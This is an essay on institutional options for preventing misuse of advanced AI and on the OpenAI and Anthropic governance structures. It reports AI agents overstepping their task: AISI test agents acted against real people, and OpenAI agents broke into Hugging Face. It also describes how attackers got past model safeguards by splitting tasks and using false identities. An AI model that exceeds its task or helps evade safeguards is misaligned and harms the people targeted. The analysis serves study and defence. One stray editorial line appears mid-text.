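# Preventing the misuse of AGI: institutional options and the limits of company mission statements

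## What misuse of advanced AI is and what an institution must do to prevent it

Misuse of advanced AI is its deliberate use by a person, group, company or state to cause harm. The most capable systems come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's declared purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, but a declared purpose does not by itself stop a criminal, a thief, an executive or a government from using the technology to cause harm. Preventing misuse is the job of institutions, which here include company boards and safety teams, legislatures, regulators, courts and treaty bodies. People disagree about which of them could do it.

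AGI has no agreed definition, but it commonly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly describes it as human-level ability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills, and calls anything above that level artificial superintelligence. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists a dozen competing terms for advanced systems, from "strong AI" to "comprehensive AI services". This vagueness matters when a rule depends on the term. If a duty begins when a company builds AGI, somebody must decide whether it has, and the company has a stake in the answer. People have already used existing models for espionage and extortion, so misuse can occur before anyone decides that a model is AGI.

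Misuse of AI differs from accidents and loss of control because someone intends the harm. In one case of misuse, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for keeping it private, used Anthropic's model Claude to break into companies and copy their customers' records, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). As an example of an accident, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with an AI coding tool and unintentionally creates a working attack program that can spread from machine to machine. In loss of control, the AI acts outside or against its instructions. This happened during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). AI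 agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Misuse is hard to identify in practice because nobody can observe intent directly. Anthropic describes a grant application for experiments on how the chikungunya virus spreads and escapes immunity, which civilian researchers apparently meant to carry out at a military institute. The experiments could help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests and the company banned the accounts, but it declined to assert that the scientists intended harm. An institution will often act too late if it waits for proof of intent, but acting without that proof will stop some honest research.

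### Four kinds of misuser

An outside customer or criminal group reaches the model through an account, either their own or someone else's. Anthropic traced a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks to a single French-speaking activist. The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, which are the passwords a customer's software uses to access the model.

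An insider or a thief can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The thieves in Anthropic's 2026 cases stole access to models but not the weights. One Russian-speaking actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Outsiders have had more success with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes one such campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That attribution comes from a competitor of Alibaba, but if it is right, the operators copied some of the model's abilities without its safeguards.

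The developer's own leaders don't need to steal access to the system to misuse it, because they decide what the safeguards are and can have them switched off. This concern rests more on argument than on incidents. Bengio argues that whoever controls the first superintelligence could use it to suppress competitors and opponents, and that the temptation will be strong because each party can tell itself that an adversary would otherwise get there first.

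If a government poses as an ordinary customer, a developer may catch it the same way it would catch a criminal. A consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks, and Anthropic banned the account. Misuse is much harder to prevent when a government owns or commands the developer, since that government may also write the law and run the police.

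### What misusers can already do

In November 2025, Anthropic published the most detailed account of an AI-run attack, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, and reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked harmless alone, and the prompts claimed that a legitimate security firm was testing its clients' defences. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

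Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check it. These figures all come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. On their own scale, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. They chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, a result that arguably deserves more weight than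 the rise.

The last sentence was in the first person. It should read: "The finding that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score matters more for prevention."

Known cases of misuse include only those that somebody caught, so tests are a cleaner measure of what a model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on a simulated company network. The attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI found that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and had no defenders, and the attacker started with access.

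AISI then spent five months building a harder test network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in the 1 December results, the two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as nonetheless calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

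Real attacks have been cruder but still disruptive. The European Commission confirmed in November 2026 that attackers had used a publicly available AI tool against it. According to reports cited in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, and the EU's cybersecurity service identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform. The Commission found no sign of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

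The evidence on biology is less settled. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, access to AI models had no significant effect on the main outcome among 153 novices. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. The two findings can both be true, because a model that answers well may still not help a novice succeed in the laboratory. Anthropic says it can no longer give the assurance about its current models that it gave about its 2025 models.

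### Four tasks and five degrees of binding force

Any institution that wants to prevent such harm has to make rules, detect breaches, verify claims and enforce the rules. Dual-use research makes it difficult to draw a line between permitted and forbidden use. Breaches can also be hard to detect. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to get round European trade controls through requests for quotes and supplier searches, and Anthropic says such work is hard to spot because each task is mundane. In addition, a developer can see only what happens on its own platform.

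Verification requires that someone else be able to check what a party says about itself, such as a developer's claim that its safeguards work or a state's claim that it is not training a forbidden model. AISI's tests do some of this checking for developers. Bengio wrote that no reliable method existed for verifying compliance with treaties.

Enforcement is the power to impose consequences. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the platform that had carried the chikungunya application, but the operator returned within days under new identities. A company can ban a customer and inform the authorities, but it cannot fine or arrest anyone.

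How far a rule binds depends on who can change it and who can act when somebody breaks it.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement, such as a mission statement on a website | The speaker, at any time | Critics, staff and customers; a regulator in some cases of deception |
| Published policy, such as a developer's safety framework | The developer | The same people, unless a law or contract gives the policy legal force |
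| Corporate charter or contract | Directors and shareholders under set procedures; the parties to the contract | Those with legal standing, such as shareholders, some public officials or the other party |
| Statute | The legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Treaty | The member states | Other member states; domestic courts where national law allows |

The table ranks instruments by legal form, which can differ from their practical force. A treaty without inspections may restrain a state less than a supply contract restrains a company that needs the supplier. A document can also bind only one party. A developer can close a customer's account for violating its usage policy, but the developer is free to rewrite that policy.

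### A criminal group plans a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal group wants to use AI to break into a company, copy its customer records and demand a ransom. It first needs access to a capable model. The developer controls the account and can check identities, block regions and ban known offenders. Resellers and legitimate customers also control some of the access, because a customer who leaves an API key exposed gives the group access to an account in good standing. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and that their activity appeared under the key owner's name.

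Once the group has access, it faces the model's safeguards, which the developer also controls. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen the traffic. GTG-1002 evaded these safeguards for a while by using false identities and dividing up its tasks, until the sustained volume of the attack exposed it. A developer can go further and restrict its most capable models to vetted users.

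The group can avoid both obstacles by using stolen weights or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Whoever guards or publishes the weights has control only until they are released. AISI found that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Attack software is no easier to recall than model weights. ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code after reports of misuse, but copies kept circulating, and researchers counted around 1,500 installations online, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*.

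A downloaded model still needs computing power. Cloud companies control rented machines and can ask who is renting them, while chip makers and export authorities influence who can buy the hardware. Controlling access to computing power offers more leverage over training a frontier model than over a single attack. The median run against Zero Energy cost $168, which would not deter a group that expects a ransom.

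That leaves the target's defences, which the company controls together with its software suppliers and any government that sets security standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to take unneeded services off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours and keep tested backups. He also cautions that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Unlike any of the developer's controls, these defences work the same way whether the group rented, stole or downloaded its model.

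## Relying on a developer's mission and ownership structure

The main argument for relying on a developer's mission and ownership structure is that its directors can hold back a dangerous model, turn away a suspect customer or dismiss a reckless chief executive before anyone outside the company knows there is a decision to make. Legislatures can take years to write a law, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Regulators generally learn what a new model can do after its developer does. If directors owe their loyalty to a public mission, and investors can't replace them for giving up profit, then the people with the best information have both the power and a reason to say no.

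In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) are wary of guardians, people inside a developer who answer to no investor and can override investors' wishes for the sake of the mission. But they grant that guardians could benefit society, because governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this fast. A company that installs guardians is betting that they will protect the public and that directors chosen by investors would not.

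The argument is strongest for misuse by the developer's own leaders. A safety team that reports to the chief executive can't do much if the chief executive orders it to switch off a safeguard, but a board can remove the chief executive. A board can also hinder criminals by delaying a model's release until its safeguards work, and thieves by insisting on better security. It can do less to prevent misuse by a government, because directors can decline a military contract but still have to obey the law.

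### Who can enforce a mission

In an ordinary company, almost nobody can enforce the mission statement. Shareholders elect the directors and can sue them, so directors who give up a great deal of profit for a good cause may lose their seats. A member of the public who thinks the company has betrayed its mission statement generally cannot sue, except perhaps where the statement deceived customers.

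A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. This duty protects directors who sacrifice some profit for that benefit, but puts little pressure on them to do so. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed by a misused model would have no claim under this duty.

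A nonprofit has no shareholders, and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits from elsewhere. This enforcement is stronger than a PBC's, because a public official can take directors to court for neglecting the mission. It is also an odd arrangement, because two elected state officials represent everyone in the world, and most people can vote for neither. Both officials also supervise many other organisations.

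### OpenAI's Charter and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2018 it published its Charter, a short statement of the principles by which it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

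Few companies have ever promised to help a competitor win, as the OpenAI Charter does. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI gave itself broad discretion, since it would judge which rivals were safety-conscious and would settle the details case by case.

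In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary's management, capped investors' profits and kept the governance of AGI technologies for itself. Microsoft, the subsidiary's main partner, had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property that excluded AGI. Formally, the nonprofit's board could put the mission ahead of any investor's interests.

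The board tested this power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it, and that they accepted a risk of wiping out the investors. Almost all employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days, and all but one of the original directors left the board.

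The OpenAI directors' legal power to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, and no court had overturned their decision. They lost because staff, investors and a partner all wanted him back and could have ruined the company by leaving. The episode is strong evidence against the idea that a board with the right to remove a chief executive can use that right when a lot of money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about a board with a well-documented safety objection, because the directors explained very little in public.

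### The agreements of October 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee included Altman and only made recommendations to the full board. The board set out wider powers for it that September. In December OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have had a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit held a minority stake and pursued charitable projects in health care, education and science.

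Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, had power over the nonprofit and pressed for changes. OpenAI gave up the plan in 2025 and instead set up a PBC under the nonprofit's control. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to this version in exchange for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates who had opposed the original plan, compared the old structure, the proposal and the result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

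| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the commercial company | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers in the row above |
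| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2 percent of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | By press reports, roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The most important commitment is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual rule, under which PBC directors balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. The commitment doesn't cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

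The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit, whose contract with the PBC was to give the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He may observe every PBC board meeting and must receive the safety information its directors get. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director was to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

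The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can remove directors too, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the nonprofit's original 26 percent stake means that removing a director over its opposition would take about nine in ten of the remaining votes. Shareholders could therefore remove a director who resists them, but this is fairly unlikely.

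OpenAI also agreed to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and to meet the California attorney general's staff regularly. If the two sides disagree about what the agreement means, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. These specific commitments are a large improvement on a general duty to humanity, because a missed deadline or a failure to appoint a director is much easier to prove than a breach of that duty.

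The largest gap in the agreements is the unclear meaning of "safety and security". OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of the phrase, and neither the board's 2024 resolution nor the contract that defines the committee's approval right is public. The committee's authority clearly covers the release of a model. It is less clear whether it covers selling an already released model to a particular customer, even though a model that is safe for most people may do great harm in the hands of one government or company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

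The nonprofit's board could also weaken the arrangement by giving up the nonprofit's Class N stock, since several of the protections last only as long as the nonprofit holds it. The California agreement leaves that decision with the board. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consented to a change of control. He could go to court, but he has no express veto.

### What became of the stop-and-assist promise

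*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it isn't among them. In the closest passage, Altman predicts that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. A company could cooperate in this way and still try to beat its rivals to AGI.

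In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't mention the missing promise. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the stop-and-assist promise intact, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI has withdrawn it. The California agreement obliges the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice lists the PBC's use of those principles among the commitments that Jennings secured, and a lawyer in her office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". OpenAI therefore has two current statements of its principles. The promise appears only in the older one, the Charter,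 but the attorneys general relied on that one.

The promise would be hard to enforce, so the most likely consequence of breaking it is embarrassment for OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. An attorney general might still argue that OpenAI breaks its agreement if it ignores principles it committed to using. A judge would then have to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" and how likely it was to build AGI within two years, and courts have no experience with either question.

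The question may soon matter in practice. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of that year, an internal system he would call AGI, according to the Not For Private Gain campaign's assessment of the first ten months under the new structure (2026). If OpenAI thinks it is that close, it is hard to see how it could rule out that a competitor of similar ability has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

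### The committee's record so far

The best evidence that the new structure restrains OpenAI is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had in practice caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's published remarks don't establish which models were late, by how long or for what reason, so it is difficult to say more. The committee may have stopped a dangerous release, or it may have asked for another week of tests. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that its requests have so far caused them little trouble.

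Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. The members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the PBC, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in is one ground of a lawsuit by California, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders could not tell whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

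If the nonprofit were short of staff, that would be its own choice, because the California Attorney General's agreement requires the PBC to supply the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit is also very rich on paper. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values those holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which the foundation made about $41 million in grants.

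That wealth creates its own problem because nearly all of it consists of OpenAI shares and rights to them. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The directors on the safety committee are allowed to consider only the mission, but the mission's charitable projects depend on the value of the company whose releases the directors might delay.

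The overlap between the boards is a more familiar kind of conflict of interest. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both boards. OpenAI's website features both companies as customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring's first year, also says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. These are allegations by campaigners, and a business tie doesn't prove that a director voted badly. But the PBC's own board decides which of its directors count as independent, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment.

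OpenAI met the one-year deadline for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The California agreement calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only there, which a strict reader might take to exclude a newcomer. Delaware's version requires only two directors outside the PBC's board, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The other nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

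Christiano asked the public not to treat his arrival as reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He advised the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about loss of control, but this advice applies equally to misuse.

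The annual report on the mission should help people do that. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" but doesn't name a date, which implies that the first was due by about late October 2026. Not For Private Gain recorded in September that OpenAI had not yet published one. It is unclear whether OpenAI has done so since, and press coverage up to early December doesn't mention a report.

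### Why *Musk v. Altman* settled so little

A court could have clarified what OpenAI's mission requires. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in 2024 and accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose he had donated to support. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Musk lost in May because he had sued too late.

People have a limited number of years to bring a legal claim, generally counted from when they learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. OpenAI publicly created its commercial subsidiary in 2019, five years before Musk's lawsuit. A late claim fails whether or not it has merit, so the court didn't need to decide, and didn't decide, whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case therefore neither proves nor rules out a breach.

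Musk's defeat doesn't stop the attorneys general from acting, since they weren't parties to the case, but it illustrates how weak private enforcement is. Musk was an unusually well-placed claimant, with personal knowledge of the founding promises and the money for years of litigation, and he still didn't get an answer. The public did learn more about the safety committee from the trial than it had from OpenAI. Both Kolter's account of the delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit come from testimony in the case.

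### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation that has never had a nonprofit parent, so it has no charitable owner for an attorney general to supervise. Its founders instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of Anthropic's directors and, by design, a majority over time.

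The trustees influence the company through the directors they pick, who vote on its budget, chief executive and safety policy. The trustees don't run the company or approve its models themselves. Their control is slower than the power of OpenAI's committee to halt a release, but it covers more kinds of decisions. For example, a board where the Trust picked most of the directors could refuse a contract unrelated to a new model's safety.

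However, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can override the Trust by dismissing its trustees, under a provision that Anthropic calls a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The full details aren't public, so outsiders don't know exactly how hard it would be to use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* refers in passing to Anthropic as a publicly traded company. If that is right, some of the votes that could remove the trustees may now belong to stock market investors with no particular attachment to the mission.

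Fried and Reiter regard the override as a sensible protection for investors, but they acknowledge that trustees who know investors can dismiss them have a reason to avoid a serious fight. Suppose a government offered Anthropic an enormous contract for a use that the trustees considered abusive. Trustees who could resist would be most useful in this situation, but the money at stake would also give investors their strongest motive to remove them.

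Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company against its charter and ends with a commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. But Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, and a favourable self-assessment is weak evidence of restraint.

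### Do guardians do too little or too much?

The usual criticism of these structures is that the people meant to protect the mission will give way to pressure for profit. According to Fried and Reiter's summary, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, describes employees with shares in the company as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

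Commercial pressure can weaken a developer's commitment to its mission even if nobody is corrupt. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, so a developer must keep raising money, and each new investor can ask for a little less caution. Large technology partners have similar leverage. Employees whose savings depend on the share price have a reason to side with managers who want to grow, and they have influence because a company can't easily replace hundreds of researchers. The mission's guardians, who have no money or staff of their own, can resist on any given day but face constant pressure from all of these groups.

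OpenAI's history fits the prediction quite well, though not perfectly. Between 2019 and 2025 the nonprofit lost its management of the business, its right to govern AGI and its claim to profits above the cap. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have taken away nearly all the nonprofit's remaining control, but two attorneys general with legal power over the nonprofit stopped the plan. Drift may be normal when guardians act alone, but in this case public officials reversed part of it.

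Fried and Reiter think this criticism misses half of the danger. Nobody can dismiss a fully insulated guardian. A contract can't reward one for benefiting humanity either, because there is no agreed way to measure that benefit. They call guardians "agents without principals". Such guardians may do too much as well as too little, and may harm both the investors and the mission.

The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides created an independent board with the power to override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars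 in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, the opposite of what the board wanted.

They see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. The directors put investors' money at risk. Afterwards Altman returned to his job, most of the directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually quit to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. On this view, the mission would have been safer if the board had done nothing.

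The comparison is useful, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two companies, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's investors were frightened but don't appear to have lost anything lasting. The company was worth $157 billion in October 2024, and the nonprofit's stake a year later implied a value of about $500 billion. It also isn't obvious that the mission suffers when safety-minded researchers leave to found new companies, since that depends on whether the new companies are more careful or only add another competitor.

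The dismissal also supports both theories. Fried and Reiter count it as a case of guardians who did too much. But pressure from employees, investors and a commercial partner, the groups that critics usually warn about, forced the directors to give way within days. A more convincing explanation may be that the board's main power was too drastic. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the whole company, so everyone with a stake in it united against the board. A request to delay one model threatens much less, and Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee can make such requests without a crisis. If so, the power to halt a release may restrain a developer more in practice than the power to fire its leader, even though it seems weaker. That power would still be of little help if the chief executive were misusing the technology.

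Fried and Reiter raise another objection, which would hold even if guardians always judged correctly. Unless most of the industry adopts guardians, rivals without them will quickly take the profitable work that a guarded developer refuses. A police agency that wants to track dissidents can try other suppliers until one agrees. The guarded developer loses revenue, the abuse still happens, and the less scrupulous company has more to spend on its next model.

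This objection is convincing for services that several developers can already provide, but weaker where one developer is ahead. If only one company can build a model that takes over a well-defended network, refusing to release it keeps that ability from everyone else until another developer catches up. That may take only four to seven months, which is how far two open-weight models trailed closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, but companies can use the time to fix the vulnerabilities that such a model would exploit. In these cases, a mission-bound board can delay access to the ability, and the value of the delay depends on what others do with it.

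OpenAI has come close to making the same argument. In a policy essay of late November 2026, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI would sooner forgo superintelligence than let people lose control of their future to it. They also complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and said that pausing training in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They want every frontier developer to make the same commitment, under shared standards that keep the more cautious companies from falling behind.

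## Relying on developers' safety policies and control of access

A developer's board decides major questions such as whether to release a model, but its staff make thousands of smaller decisions, including which requests the model refuses and which accounts to close. The best argument for relying on those staff to prevent misuse is that they can see it first. Police usually learn of a hacking campaign from its victims, but the developer has had the attacker's instructions on its servers from the start.

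Developers can also act within days. On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from recent tests that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the highest danger level in its cybersecurity policy. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A law tends to permit or forbid something for everyone, whereas a developer can let a hospital's security team search for flaws in its own software and refuse the same request from an anonymous account. If that goes wrong, the developer can withdraw the model, provided it hasn't released the weights. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concedes that being able to withdraw a model makes most misuse less alarming, because people will probably notice small abuses before anyone manages a large one. That argument works well for extortion, which criminals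 scale up by repeating it, but poorly for a pathogen, because the first serious misuse could be catastrophic.

### From threat model to release decision

Developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which set out the worst dangers they test for and the safeguards each level of danger requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and procedures for changing the policy.

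A developer's safety policy starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Most of the misuse that Anthropic has reported, such as data theft by ShinyHunters affiliates or the surveillance system for Mali, would be far less severe than this definition requires, so developers have to handle it under their ordinary usage rules.

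OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model at the High level makes an existing kind of attack significantly easier, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
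| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and put safeguards against misuse in place before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they must achieve |

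Staff then test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker may find a way past refusals. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which weighs all the evidence and can reach a different conclusion than the scores suggest.

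If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how a malicious user could cause the harm and what would stop them. The staff can argue that the model won't help even when users try to trick it, that monitors will catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. They also have to estimate the risk that remains.

The group then recommends whether to release the model, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and can decide without consulting the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework itself adds little protection against a reckless or malicious chief executive beyond what the board and its safety committee provide.

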